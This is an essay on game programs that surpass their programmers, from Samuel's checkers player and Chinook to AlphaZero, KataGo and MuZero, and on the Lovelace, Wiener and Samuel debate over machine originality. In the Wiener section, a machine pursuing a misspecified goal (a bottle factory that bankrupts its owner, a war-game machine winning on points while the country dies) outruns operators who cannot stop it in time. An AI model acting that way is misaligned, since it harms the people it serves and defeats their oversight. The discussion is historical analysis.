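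Murray Campbell was the best chess player on the IBM team, according to Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. He told the Computer History Museum that he had played at "expert level" in his youth, just below master, and had once won the Alberta championship. His rating peaked at about 2200. Schaeffer and Plaat put Kasparov's rating before the 1997 match at 2820. With a 620-point lead, Kasparov should score about 97%, so Campbell could have expected about a sixth of a point from six games, whereas Deep Blue, which he helped build, scored 3½.

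The AlphaGo team had a stronger player in Aja Huang, one of the program's main authors, who placed its stones on the board in Seoul. He is an amateur 6 dan, a high amateur grade but still far below Lee Sedol's level.

Schaeffer, who led the Chinook project, came from computer chess. In *Man Versus Machine*, his account of Chinook's 1992 world championship match, he described himself as "not being a checkers player". During the games he relied on the program's scores to judge who was ahead.

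Campbell thought few people excelled at both chess and programming. Strong chess programs usually came from people who were very good at one and at least adequate at the other. His main exception was Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion who led the team behind Hitech, one of the best chess machines of the 1980s. Campbell worked on both Hitech and Deep Thought, and came to consider Deep Thought the better design because Hitech was harder to expand. Berliner was a much better player than Hsu or Campbell, but Deep Thought got better results than Hitech.

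### What each kind of win proves

A program needs little skill to beat a programmer who plays badly, but even that isn't guaranteed. Campbell's first chess program, which he wrote with other students in about 1978, "didn't play particularly well", and he was probably better than it was. About 20 years later, his own play had not changed much, and he was far weaker than Deep Blue, which he helped build.

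Beating the programmer is a low standard, but a single case is enough to refute the claim that a program can never play better than its author, even if that author plays badly. If programmers could pass on only the skill they had, Samuel's program would have played no better than Samuel. He published no games against it, so the evidence that it played better depends partly on his word, but there is no reasonable doubt that Deep Blue and Chinook played better than their programmers.

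Beating a world champion takes far more skill than beating the programmer, but it doesn't by itself show that a program can beat its designers. Kasparov did not build Deep Blue, so we have to infer that the program would beat its designers because it beat Kasparov and he would have beaten them. This reasoning can fail. An amateur who knows how to exploit KataGo's failure to recognize rings of stones can beat a program that beats professionals, and a program's designers may know its weaknesses better than anyone. But nobody has suggested that Campbell knew a trick that would have let him beat Deep Blue.

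One objection is that a pocket calculator also beats its maker at long division, and nobody finds this remarkable. In Ashby's terms, the calculator does this without outplaying its maker. Beating one's maker is indeed not in itself a sign of intelligence, and the comparison describes fairly well what a game-playing program gains from speed alone.

The comparison with a calculator is weaker for the program's judgement. A calculator's maker knows a method that always gives the right answer and can check any result with pencil and paper. Deep Blue's designers had no such method for chess and could not always tell a bug from a good move. AlphaZero's designers knew how to recognise a win but did not know which judgements would lead to one.

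The programmer is more like a coach. Coaches often train pupils who come to play better than they do, because a coach needs to recognise good play and set useful exercises but doesn't need to match the pupil's play. Programs that improve by practice resemble such pupils, except that a pupil can already learn, whereas Samuel had to write the learning procedure as well. The comparison fits Deep Blue and Chinook badly because people set nearly all their weights by hand.

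### Chinook and Marion Tinsley

Chinook is the clearest case of modest players building a champion. Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta began the project in 1989. A year later the program came second to Marion Tinsley in the US championship, which earned it the right to challenge him for the world title. The American and English checkers federations refused to let a machine play for a human title. Tinsley was bored with human opponents and wanted the match, so he resigned as champion. The federations then created a separate championship between the best human and the best program.

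Tinsley was probably the best checkers player ever. He lost no more than five serious games in the four decades before the match, by either of the two counts that Schaeffer and his colleagues have given.

Chinook used alpha-beta search, and in 1992 it looked at least 19 ply ahead on average. Its evaluation function was a weighted sum of about two dozen main features. The team tried to set the weights automatically, but tuning them by hand worked better. Chinook also had tables of results for every position with seven or fewer pieces and for some with eight. After the match, the team found errors in some of these tables.

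The match took place in London in August 1992. Schaeffer publicly predicted that Tinsley would win by 4–0 or 5–1 and privately feared worse. Only six games had a winner.

| Game | Winner | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Tinsley | Chinook followed a weak opening line from a published manual |
| 8 | Chinook | Tinsley tried to simplify a complicated position and chose the wrong move |
| 14 | Chinook | Tinsley made a mistake in a level position |
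| 18 | Tinsley | Chinook stopped responding, and its team resigned a drawn position |
| 25 | Tinsley | An unfamiliar order of moves took Chinook out of its opening book |
| 39 | Tinsley | The team, one win behind, had changed the program's settings in the hope of winning |

In game 14, Chinook was about to play the move Schaeffer favoured, but at a depth of 21 ply the move's score fell from 0.53 of a checker to 0.30, and the program chose another. Schaeffer thought this was a mistake until Tinsley told him after the game that his preferred move would only have drawn. The program had evidently chosen better than its programmer. It did so by looking much further ahead than he could, so this is evidence that it beat him, but not that it played with more skill.

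Tinsley won the match by four wins to two, with 33 draws. Chinook might have done better without the forfeit in game 18, when it was leading, but Tinsley had also missed a win in game 7. Schaeffer had no doubt that the better player had won.

Chinook and Tinsley met again in Boston in August 1994. Chinook now had a faster computer, larger endgame tables and a much better opening book. After six draws, Tinsley withdrew because of his health, and doctors diagnosed cancer a few days later. He died in April 1995. Chinook became champion by forfeit, or "due to human frailty", as the University of Alberta's *Project Milestones* puts it.

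The organisers quickly replaced Tinsley with his protégé Don Lafferty, who knew most of Tinsley's opening secrets. The Chinook team considered Lafferty the second-best human player. Lafferty and Chinook each won one game and drew the other 18. In a rematch in January 1995, Chinook won one game and drew the other 31. Its loss to Lafferty in Boston was its only one in 196 games against masters, grandmasters and commercial programs in 1994 and 1995, and the team traced it to a programming error.

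These results make it very likely that Chinook was the best checkers player in the world by 1995, but they do not settle whether it was better than a healthy Tinsley in 1994. Tinsley had struggled to save one of the six games in Boston, but he had not lost any.

### Who counts as the creator

During the London match Tinsley said, "Chinook was programmed by Jonathan, but I am programmed by God." This gave Schaeffer too much credit, because Norman Treloar, the team's checkers expert, designed Chinook's knowledge of the game. Schaeffer considered Treloar's contribution the biggest of all. Martin Bryant, who had written a rival program, supplied the opening book for the 1994 match, having collected most of its moves from published analysis.

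The strongest programs outperformed their creators even if everyone who supplied knowledge counts as a creator. Treloar knew checkers far better than Schaeffer did, but Chinook came close to Tinsley's level, which no other human had done. Joel Benjamin and the other grandmasters who advised the Deep Blue team were weaker than Kasparov. Thousands of amateurs played the games that trained AlphaGo's first network, and probably none of them could have won a match against Lee Sedol.

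A program can beat each of its contributors without exceeding their combined knowledge. Suppose one expert excels in the opening, another in the middle game and a third in the endgame. A program that copied the best part of each could beat all three. Deep Blue's opening book, middle-game features and endgame tables came from different people and calculations, so some of its strength probably came from combining them in this way.

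Pooling human moves explains much less of AlphaGo's strength, because the network that only imitated human players was far weaker than the complete program. AlphaZero is the simplest case, because no players supplied it with games, openings or piece values. Its creators were its designers and the people whose methods they used.

Human advice can also make a program worse. Chinook's first loss in the London match began with a line from a manual. While checking Bryant's openings for the 1994 match, the program found errors in several hundred positions, mostly where human analysts had misjudged the endgame.

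### From beating people to perfect play

Tinsley's illness left Chinook without the opponent it needed. Another way to judge a player is to compare its moves with perfect play, which requires solving the game. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

A proof of this kind needs a strategy with which Black never loses and another with which White never loses. Each strategy must include a reply to every move the opponent might make, but it needs only one good move in each position, so the proof can skip most of the roughly 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions.

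The computers worked from both ends of the game:

1. Working backwards, they found the result of every position with one piece, then two, and so on up to ten. This produced a table of 39 trillion positions, each marked as a win, loss or draw.
2. Working forwards from the start, they searched until the lines they needed reached positions in the table. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so pieces disappear quickly and many lines get there soon.

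One of Black's opening moves, from square 9 to square 13, illustrates the reasoning. White can reply by moving from 22 to 17, which forces Black to capture and leads to a drawn position. The computers showed that Black can at least draw against each of White's six other replies. With best play, this opening therefore leads to a draw. The computers completed the proof by showing that none of Black's other first moves wins.

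The forward search covered about 10¹⁴ positions, or roughly one in five million possible positions. Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* reported that dozens of computers had worked night and day for 18 years, but the project's timeline shows a break from 1997 to 2001, after a first attempt failed. The tables for up to eight pieces, which had originally taken seven years to compute, took the team only a month in 2001.

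Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that solving checkers would "once and for all establish computers as better than all fallible humans". In one sense it does, because a player who follows the solution's strategy from the normal starting position cannot lose, and no match or rating is needed to confirm this.

The claim is too strong in other respects. Serious players consider the normal starting position boring, so tournaments choose the first three moves at random, and the proof needed to solve only 19 of these openings. The stored proof shows how to avoid losing, but it doesn't necessarily contain the moves that punish an opponent's mistake, and a player who drew every game would win few tournaments. The proof also doesn't establish who was better in 1994, because the version of Chinook that played Tinsley was not perfect.

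Nobody has solved chess or Go from the normal starting position, so claims that a program is superhuman at those games still depend on results against people, or against programs that have beaten people.

### How much a short match proves

A match score can be turned into an estimated Elo lead by reversing the earlier formula. If a player scores a share S of the points, then

lead = 400 × log₁₀(S / (1 − S)).

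Deep Blue scored 3½ out of 6, so S / (1 − S) is 3.5/2.5, or 1.4, and the lead is 58 points. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee gives a ratio of 4 and a lead of about 240 points. These are the best estimates from the scores alone, but very different leads could easily have produced the same scores.

The table gives an approximate 95% range for each lead. A negative number in the range means the winner may have been the weaker player. The last column gives the chance that one of two equal players would beat the other by at least that margin.

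| Match | Winner's score | Estimated lead | 95% range | Chance if equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinsley v Chinook, 1992 | 20½–18½ | 18 | −25 to +61 | 27% |
| Deep Blue v Kasparov, 1997 | 3½–2½ | 58 | −170 to +300 | 39% |
| AlphaGo v Lee Sedol, 2016 | 4–1 | 240 | −160 to +920 | 19% |
| AlphaZero v Stockfish, 2018 | 574½–425½ | 52 | +44 to +60 | almost 0 |

The 39% for Deep Blue is the chance that a player no better than Kasparov would score 3½ or more in the match, assuming that equal players draw half their games, as Deep Blue and Kasparov did. Deep Blue and Kasparov would have had to play about 70 games for the 95% range around Deep Blue's estimated 58-point rating lead to exclude zero. AlphaZero's estimated lead over Stockfish was slightly smaller, but it came from 1,000 games and leaves little doubt about which program was stronger under those conditions.

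Schaeffer's team had the same difficulty when testing its own work. Before the London match, a version of Chinook with Treloar's new ideas scored 53.5% against the previous version, which suggests a lead of about 24 rating points. Schaeffer did not consider the result significant.

The calculation also assumes that neither player changes during the match, which is rarely true. Kasparov was shaken by the second game in 1997. Schaeffer altered Chinook's settings before game 29 and again later, and thought the program that played the last 12 games was not the same one that played the first 28. The uncertainty is therefore larger than the table shows.

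AlphaGo Master's 60 straight online wins against top professionals greatly strengthen the case that AlphaGo was better than the best humans. A player with an advantage of less than about 480 Elo points over those opponents would win 60 games in a row less than once in 40 attempts. IBM dismantled Deep Blue after its match with Kasparov, so no comparable results exist for it. The six-game match showed that Deep Blue could beat Kasparov, but it is weak evidence that Deep Blue was the stronger player.

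A narrow score does not count against a program either. As Campbell told the Computer History Museum, even a program stronger than any human will fail to win some games. A grandmaster who avoids mistakes will probably draw, however good the machine is.

### Shin Jin-seo's series against KataGo

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, won a three-game series against KataGo in Seoul. The organisers arranged it for the tenth anniversary of Lee Sedol's match with AlphaGo. Lee had played on even terms, whereas Shin started each game with two black stones already on the board, an advantage worth about 18½ points.

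| Game | Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | Shin resigned | 245 |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4½ points | 290 |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11½ points | 221 |

Shin also had much more time. According to Segye Ilbo, he had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. KataGo made 145 moves in the second game, so it used at most about 48 minutes. It ran on four consumer graphics cards.

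KataGo was still stronger than any human under these limits. Korea JoongAng Daily's *'Shin-telligence' beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that KataGo could consider 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If these were simulations, that is more than six times the number at which Wang and colleagues judged KataGo to be much stronger than the best humans. It would presumably have been even stronger with more time or better hardware.

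Later coverage sometimes left out these details. In September, PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* omitted the two stones from its headline and called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. That is wrong, because Kellin Pelrine had beaten KataGo many times without extra stones by exploiting its weakness against rings. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) is more precise and calls Shin's win the first official series win over KataGo under the competition's conditions.

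Before the match, Shin said that an even game against KataGo was "currently impossible" to win, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. Afterwards, he did not think his victory compared with Lee's single win against AlphaGo, and he was not confident that he could beat KataGo consistently even with two stones.

The series is more useful for measuring the gap. When one side wins nearly every even game, the score will be much the same whether the gap is large or enormous, so a handicap that leaves the result in doubt gives a better estimate. Some analysts had thought Shin might need six stones, according to The Korea Times. In its report on the second game, Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that KataGo had often beaten professionals who started with three or four.

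Shin's result suggests that a two-stone handicap may make him about even with KataGo, but three games are too few to settle it. If they were exactly even at that handicap, he would win at least two games out of three half the time.

The first game also shows why estimates of winning chances should be read with care. The broadcast gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of every game, yet he lost one of the three. These estimates are based on both sides playing about as accurately as a program, but a human with a large lead still has to avoid mistakes for more than a hundred moves.

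Shin tried to keep his lead by avoiding fights, although he started one in the second game and won it. He thought KataGo's weakness was that it was "too perfect" and would not take desperate risks when it was behind. Schaeffer had noticed a similar fault in Chinook. In game 25 against Tinsley, the program calculated that it was losing and gave up a checker, when another move would have forced Tinsley to find a long winning line. It chose moves as if its opponent could see everything it had calculated. Before the 1994 match, the team changed Chinook to prefer drawn positions in which a human might go wrong. A version of KataGo designed to provoke mistakes might have been harder for Shin to beat, even with the same two stones.

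## Whether a program can produce what its programmer did not put in

Long before any program beat its author at checkers, people were arguing about whether a machine could do more than its makers knew how to do. Much of the argument goes back to an 1843 note by the English mathematician Ada Lovelace on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

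In *Notes by the Translator*, Lovelace warned readers against exaggerating the engine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In her view, it could follow mathematical reasoning but could not discover new truths before mathematicians did. She did expect the engine to help indirectly, because rearranging formulas to suit it would make people see old subjects in a new light. *Ada Lovelace* (2012), a notebook that reprints the whole note, treats the passage as a reservation about an invention whose importance was still uncertain.

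The objection, read literally, leaves room for a learning program. Samuel knew how to order a computer to adjust its weights after every move, and it did so without his knowing what the weights would turn out to be.

The British mathematician Alan Turing answered several versions of Lovelace's objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had described the machine she knew and had not shown that no machine could ever learn. Some people said a machine can never do anything really new, and Turing replied that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from what others had taught them. Others said a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He thought people who deny that machines can surprise us assume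 that anyone who learns a fact immediately grasps everything that follows from it.

Surprise alone is weak evidence of originality, because a programmer's mistakes can also make a program behave surprisingly. Turing's remark that people don't immediately see all the consequences of a fact is more useful. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine whether the first player can force a win, but nobody knows the answer.

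Turing also proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it. Because the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside, Turing thought it strange to insist that a machine does only what we know how to order. Another early text, *Computers and Automata*, called for a general learning program that a user could teach things its programmer had never thought of, and predicted that this would take entirely new ideas. AlphaZero partly meets this goal. Its training loop would work on board games that DeepMind's programmers had never considered, but somebody would still have to program in each game's rules.

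### Ashby's selecting machine

In 1952 Ashby suggested how a chess program might come to judge positions better than its designer. The program would vary its play at random and keep the variations that led to wins. The designer would have to recognise a win, which is easy, but would not have to know which moves lead to one.

Ashby's argument was about more than chess. According to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, the introduction to a chapter of his collected writings, the journal version addressed the old claim that nothing can show more design than its designer put in, which people had used to argue for the existence of God. Ashby answered that a machine able to learn from experience can eventually show more design than its maker gave it, because its surroundings supply the rest.

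In his 1956 paper on amplifying intelligence, Ashby compared selection with physical power. Medieval engineers knew about levers and pulleys, and must often have said that no machine could put out more work than a man put into it. Yet a man shovelling coal into a furnace can keep a whole factory running without breaking any law of physics, because his small effort releases the much larger energy of the coal. Ashby thought a designer could likewise make a small selection that sets a much larger one going.

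He measured the size of a selection in bits, where choosing one item from N takes log₂ N bits. In his example, a man who knows two plumbers decides to call the one named Green, which is a one-bit choice. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a choice of log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits. The secretary has done far more selecting, although both picked the same plumber.

The same measure applies to Samuel's program. When Samuel fixed the sign of the piece advantage, he chose between normal checkers and the give-away game, which is one bit. The program then picked 16 terms from a list of 38, which it could have done in about 22 billion ways, and gave each one a sign. Those choices come to about 34 + 16 = 50 bits, without counting the sizes of the weights. This comparison overstates the program's share, however, because Samuel had already made a very large selection,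 which is hard to measure, when he wrote the list of terms and the learning procedure.

Ashby had built a device, the homeostat, that worked on this principle. It consisted of four interacting boxes, each with a needle. If the needles did not settle at the centre, the device tried new internal connections from about 300,000 random combinations until they did. Ashby stressed that the designer had not foreseen which combinations would work.

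When he presented the chess argument at the Macy conference, the engineers Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner raised two objections between them. One was that randomness adds no information, so it can't be the source of better play.

This is true of randomness by itself, as Ashby later illustrated. He calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out any given short equation, in a suitable code, more than 100,000 times a second. They spell out false equations just as often. Ashby concluded that producing new ideas is easy and that the hard part is discarding the bad ones, which the results of games would do in his chess program.

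The information in the homeostat's results came from outside, because the device reacted to whatever state its boxes were in. AlphaZero played only against itself, under rules that DeepMind had written into the program, so its training depended entirely on that program and a supply of random numbers. Ashby's answer requires the surroundings to supply the extra design, and AlphaZero's surroundings did not. Its results were informative because the computer had worked out consequences of the rules that nobody had worked out before, which is closer to Turing's explanation than to Ashby's.

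The other objection was that strategy can't be separated from analysis. Judging a position means estimating what a full analysis would find, so a program that judges well may have done its analysis earlier. This describes AlphaZero fairly well, since its network learned from the searches in its practice games. It also makes Ashby's distinction between beating and outplaying less sharp, because a program that looks no further ahead than its designer during a game may still be drawing on far more earlier calculation. Human judgement has similar origins, though. A grandmaster who sees at a glance that a position is lost has usually studied many like it, and few people would say that such a player lacks judgement.

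### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Norbert Wiener took up the question in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article published in *Science* in May 1960 and based on a lecture he had given the previous December. He begins by rejecting the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. Wiener thought people drew false comfort from this belief, because they took it to mean that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers" and may therefore be dangerous. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, treats the article as the start of a new way of thinking about people and machines in that decade.

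Wiener's main example was checkers. He wrote that programs could become markedly better than their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, somewhat longer than the 8 or 10 hours Samuel had reported. People who had played them found them original in their tactics and in the weights they gave to different features. Wiener concluded that the programmer no longer had completely effective control over them.

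That conclusion is stronger than the example supports. Samuel could not control the program's moves in the sense of knowing better ones, but he could switch it off at any time.

Wiener had a better argument, based on speed. He accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but argued that the machine may have finished its task long before they do. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because his nerves do not carry signals about the position of his limbs. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch but not know in time that it is needed. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsold stock before he learned that it should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points even though the country did not survive, if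 the rules of the game did not match the country's actual aims. Wiener therefore advised people to be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September. In the passages quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he restated the belief Wiener had rejected, that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" unless the machine malfunctions. He wrote that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified. It can do nothing until someone tells it how to proceed. Samuel argued that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

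Samuel's reply is puzzling at first, because his own program was Wiener's best example and he was denying what it seemed to show. A later article in *Fortune* helps explain it. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reported that the checkers program now consistently beat Samuel, which is more than he had said in his 1959 paper. But Samuel insisted that it won only through memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in seconds a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years, and that it used no information or technique unknown to people. In Ashby's terms, Samuel was saying that the program had beaten him without outplaying him.

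His explanation fits the program's search and rote learning better than it fits the learned weights, because changing the weights changes which moves the program chooses even when it searches no further. Nobody knew those weights until the program had finished training, although Samuel could have worked them out with pencil and paper, given enough years.

Samuel also told Burck that teaching a machine to be intelligent seems to take a higher order of intelligence, "or at least of understanding", than having the intelligence the machine imitates. If he meant a better understanding of the game, his own program is a counterexample, since he understood learning much better than he understood checkers.

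Neither man changed his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". When U.S. News & World Report asked Wiener whether computers might someday get the upper hand, he said there was definitely a danger if people did not take a realistic attitude (*Machines Smarter Than Men?*). In notes on one of Wiener's early papers, Samuel (1981) accused him of later developing an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation".

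Samuel and Wiener disagreed less than this suggests, since both expected the harm to come from people's mistakes. The early paper held that machines are dangerous because they embody human stupidity and shortcomings, not because they have a will of their own, and Samuel still thought so in 1981. In the magazine interview, Wiener described the danger as essentially intellectual laziness. He doubted that people would notice their mistakes in time.

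### Who supplied what

The four main programs allow a more exact test of Samuel's claim, because their designers recorded where each part came from. The table describes Samuel's program as it was in 1959, before he began training it on master games.

| | Samuel's program | Deep Blue | AlphaGo | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Samuel | IBM team | DeepMind | DeepMind |
| Rules | Samuel | IBM team | DeepMind | DeepMind |
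| Features | Samuel listed 38; the program chose which 16 to use | IBM team and grandmasters, about 8,000 | DeepMind supplied 48 input grids; the networks learned the rest | DeepMind supplied the board encoding; the network learned the rest |
| Weights | The program | People, nearly all by hand | The program | The program |
| Example games | The program's own | Grandmasters' games, mainly for choosing opening moves | 160,000 games between people, then the program's own | The program's own |
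| Search method | Samuel | IBM team | DeepMind | DeepMind |

People supplied the goal, the rules and the search method for every program. Deep Blue fits Samuel's description best, since people also supplied its features and nearly all its weights, and the machine did the calculating. Even so, Deep Blue chose moves that its designers could not explain without long study.

In the other three programs, the weights came from training, and in AlphaZero so did almost everything else used to tell a good position from a bad one. People already knew the piece values AlphaZero learned, but the bishop manoeuvre that Schut and colleagues tried to teach to a grandmaster of world championship standard is harder to explain on Samuel's view. If a player of that strength could not find the moves unaided, the program's designers very probably had not put them in.

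Samuel was right that the goal came from the designers. AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre weakens the enemy king's shelter, and a spectator might naturally call that the program's intention. It is what Samuel meant by a subsidiary intention, because weakening the shelter matters only as a way to win, and people had set winning as the goal. None of the four programs pursued any other goal, although their skill did not come from their designers.

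Designers may still write down something different from what they want. Samuel's rote-learning program worked toward the purpose he had put into it, but it would not finish off a won game until he added a preference for quick wins. This was a small-scale example of the problem Wiener warned about. It did no harm because Samuel could look at the games and change the program.

The cases also support Wiener's claim that people come to understand their machines late. KataGo's weakness against rings of stones went unnoticed for years, and researchers were still working out what AlphaZero had learned long after its matches with Stockfish. But the delay does no harm in a board game, so these cases are no evidence that people would fail to stop a dangerous machine in time.

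### What the designer's procedure explains

Samuel's side can still reasonably answer that the designer supplied the procedure that produced the skill, though not the skill itself. According to Burck, Samuel expected programs much more flexible than his own, which would modify their own rules or even design a more powerful machine, but he maintained that none of this could happen until a person had shown the machine how to proceed.

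AlphaZero fits that description. It did not work by magic and had no will. People wrote its training loop, loss formula and search, and with enough patience they could have made every adjustment by hand. As Marcus argued, what they built in mattered a great deal. Everything in the finished network came from this procedure, the rules of the game and the random numbers.

However, this answer leaves out the part of Samuel's claim that made it reassuring. If a designer has to supply only the procedure, they can build a program with abilities that they lack and cannot fully check. Similarly, Ashby's man at the furnace drives a factory that his muscles could never turn, even though energy is conserved, as the medieval engineers would have insisted.

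The training procedure probably does not determine everything the program learns, either. AlphaZero's training method was the same in every run, but only some runs settled on the Berlin defence, so the difference must have been due to chance. DeepMind's programmers can take credit for a method that finds good openings, but they did not put in a preference for the Berlin.

A defender of Samuel could reply that "put in" covers everything that follows from the program and its data, including the random numbers. That makes the claim true of any working computer, but not very informative. By the same standard, whoever settled the rules of checkers put in the fact that the game is a draw with perfect play, although Schaeffer's team did not prove it until 2007.

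If a program's skill belongs to whoever supplied the procedure for acquiring it, then by the same standard Kasparov's skill belongs to his genes and his teachers. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two other pioneers of artificial intelligence, argued that people are no more and no less determined than computers. In Burck's account, they held that genes program a person at birth and that everything afterwards depends on how the person absorbs what life provides. Samuel would have rejected the comparison, because he thought that people, unlike machines, have a will.

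He allowed for one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acts independently of people. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added an estimate that copying the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents per cell and 1 cent per connection. But at those prices, the article's own figures of 10 billion cells and about 100 connections per cell give a cost of only about $10 billion.

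AlphaGo and AlphaZero learned by changing the strengths of connections in a network, as the experimental brain-like machines of Samuel's time did, though their networks were far simpler than a brain. Both programs produced moves that surprised the world's best players, and neither showed any sign of a will. Samuel had assumed that a machine could be original only if it had a will, which is why he thought Wiener must believe in magic, but Wiener's claim about the checkers program required only that it learn something its programmer did not know.

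## What a board game supplies that most tasks lack

Samuel's program learned things about checkers that he did not know, but he had chosen the game because it suited learning. He wrote in 1959 that a game leaves out the complications of detail that come with a real-life problem. He preferred checkers to chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate on learning.

### Samuel's reasons for choosing checkers

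Samuel listed five things that he wanted from the activity:

1. No known procedure should guarantee success. He estimated that exploring every line of a checkers game would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves and take 10²¹ centuries, even at three choices per nanosecond.
2. The activity should have a definite goal and at least one intermediate sign of progress that the programmer knows to be good. In checkers the goal is to leave the opponent unable to move, and the main sign of progress is having more pieces.
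3. The rules should be definite and known.
4. People should already know enough about the activity to test the program's progress.
5. Many people should be familiar with it, so that they can follow what the program is doing and play against it.

Samuel admitted that many economically important problems lack definite, known rules. A program could in principle work out the rules as part of its learning, but he thought that complication "might well be left until later".

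AlphaZero managed without the intermediate sign of progress, since it learned from the final results of its games.

### What AlphaZero's training relied on

AlphaZero still needed a definite goal and known rules. Its training loop also depended on other conditions, which are easy to overlook because board games meet them so readily.

| Condition | What it does in AlphaZero's training |
|---|---|
| A definite result | Labels every position in a finished game, so nobody has to judge the moves |
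| An exact simulator | Lets the search try a move, see where it leads, then go back and try another |
| A full view of the position | Lets the program judge a position without guessing what the opponent is hiding |
| Two opposed players | Makes a copy of the program a suitable opponent |
| Unlimited free practice | Provides enough games to average out luck and correct the network's errors |

A game-playing program can get an amount of practice that is hard to match outside a computer. At an hour per game, AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess would have taken about 5,000 years. Its mistakes in those games also did no harm.

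In a two-player board game such as checkers or Go, one side's gain is always the other's loss. The theory that self-play can reach an unexploitable strategy assumes this condition, and when it holds, a program can prepare for human opponents without ever playing against one. The program practices against a copy of itself that improves along with it, so the practice stays at a useful level of difficulty.

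### Planning without built-in rules

DeepMind's program MuZero took up the complication that Samuel had postponed. AlphaZero's search had relied on built-in rules throughout. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules in the search with a model that MuZero learns from experience. The model has three parts:

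- A representation function h turns the current board or screen, with some recent history, into a list of numbers called a hidden state, s.
- A dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible move a, and predicts the immediate reward r and the next hidden state: (r, s′) = g(s, a).
- A prediction function f gives the move probabilities and the value for any hidden state: (p, v) = f(s).

MuZero searches much as AlphaZero does, but through hidden states instead of real positions. During training, it runs its model five steps ahead along games it has played and adjusts the weights so that the predicted rewards match the real ones, the move probabilities match the search's choices, and the values match how the games went. The hidden state doesn't have to represent the board in any recognisable way, as long as the predictions are right.

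MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games, with a median score about 20 times that of human testers. In Go, the learned model worked as well as the exact rules even in ten-second searches, about 100 times longer than those used in training. In the Atari games, play stopped improving beyond about 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate there.

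MuZero still needed a simulator, an ordinary program that ran the games, listed the legal moves on the real board and reported the results. It also used 20 billion frames for each Atari game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. A version designed to learn from fewer frames used 200 million, or about 39 days of play, and its median score was about seven times the human score. The designers also made some adjustments by hand. In chess, they gave MuZero the last 100 positions, instead of the eight that AlphaZero received, so that it could predict draws correctly.

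### Hidden information

Schrittwieser and colleagues noted that their method did not directly address games such as poker, where players cannot see each other's cards. In chess, the value of a position depends only on what can happen next. In poker, a bet with a strong hand earns more if the opponent knows that the player sometimes bets with a weak one. As Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, the value of a decision therefore depends partly on what the player would have done with other cards. A good player must mix bluffs and bets on strong hands in the right proportions.

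Plain self-play can fail to find those proportions. In matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. Anna wins if the choices match, and Ben wins if they differ. Suppose both start with heads. Ben learns to choose tails, Anna switches to tails, Ben returns to heads, and Anna follows. Each change improves that player's results against the current opponent, but after four changes both are back where they started. The only strategy an opponent cannot exploit is to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. Programs that learn gradually may circle around this strategy without settling on it. Chess does not have this problem in principle, because a best move remains best even if the opponent expects it.

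Poker programs dealt with hidden cards by working from what everyone could see and keeping a probability for every hand a player might hold. In Texas hold'em, a player can hold only 1,326 different hands. The program Libratus beat top professionals at the two-player game, and in 2019 Meta's researchers introduced Pluribus, which played against several opponents at once. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's new game AI is set to be a game changer*, Pluribus's techniques could not be transferred to the board game Stratego, where a game often lasts hundreds of moves.

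Stratego also has far more hidden information. Each player arranges 40 pieces, including a flag that the opponent tries to capture, and a piece's type stays hidden from the opponent until it fights. A player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, so a program cannot keep a separate probability for each arrangement.

DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, learned by self-play with a changed reward that stops the cycling. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

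new reward = r − η log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) + η log(π′(a′) / π′_ref(a′)).

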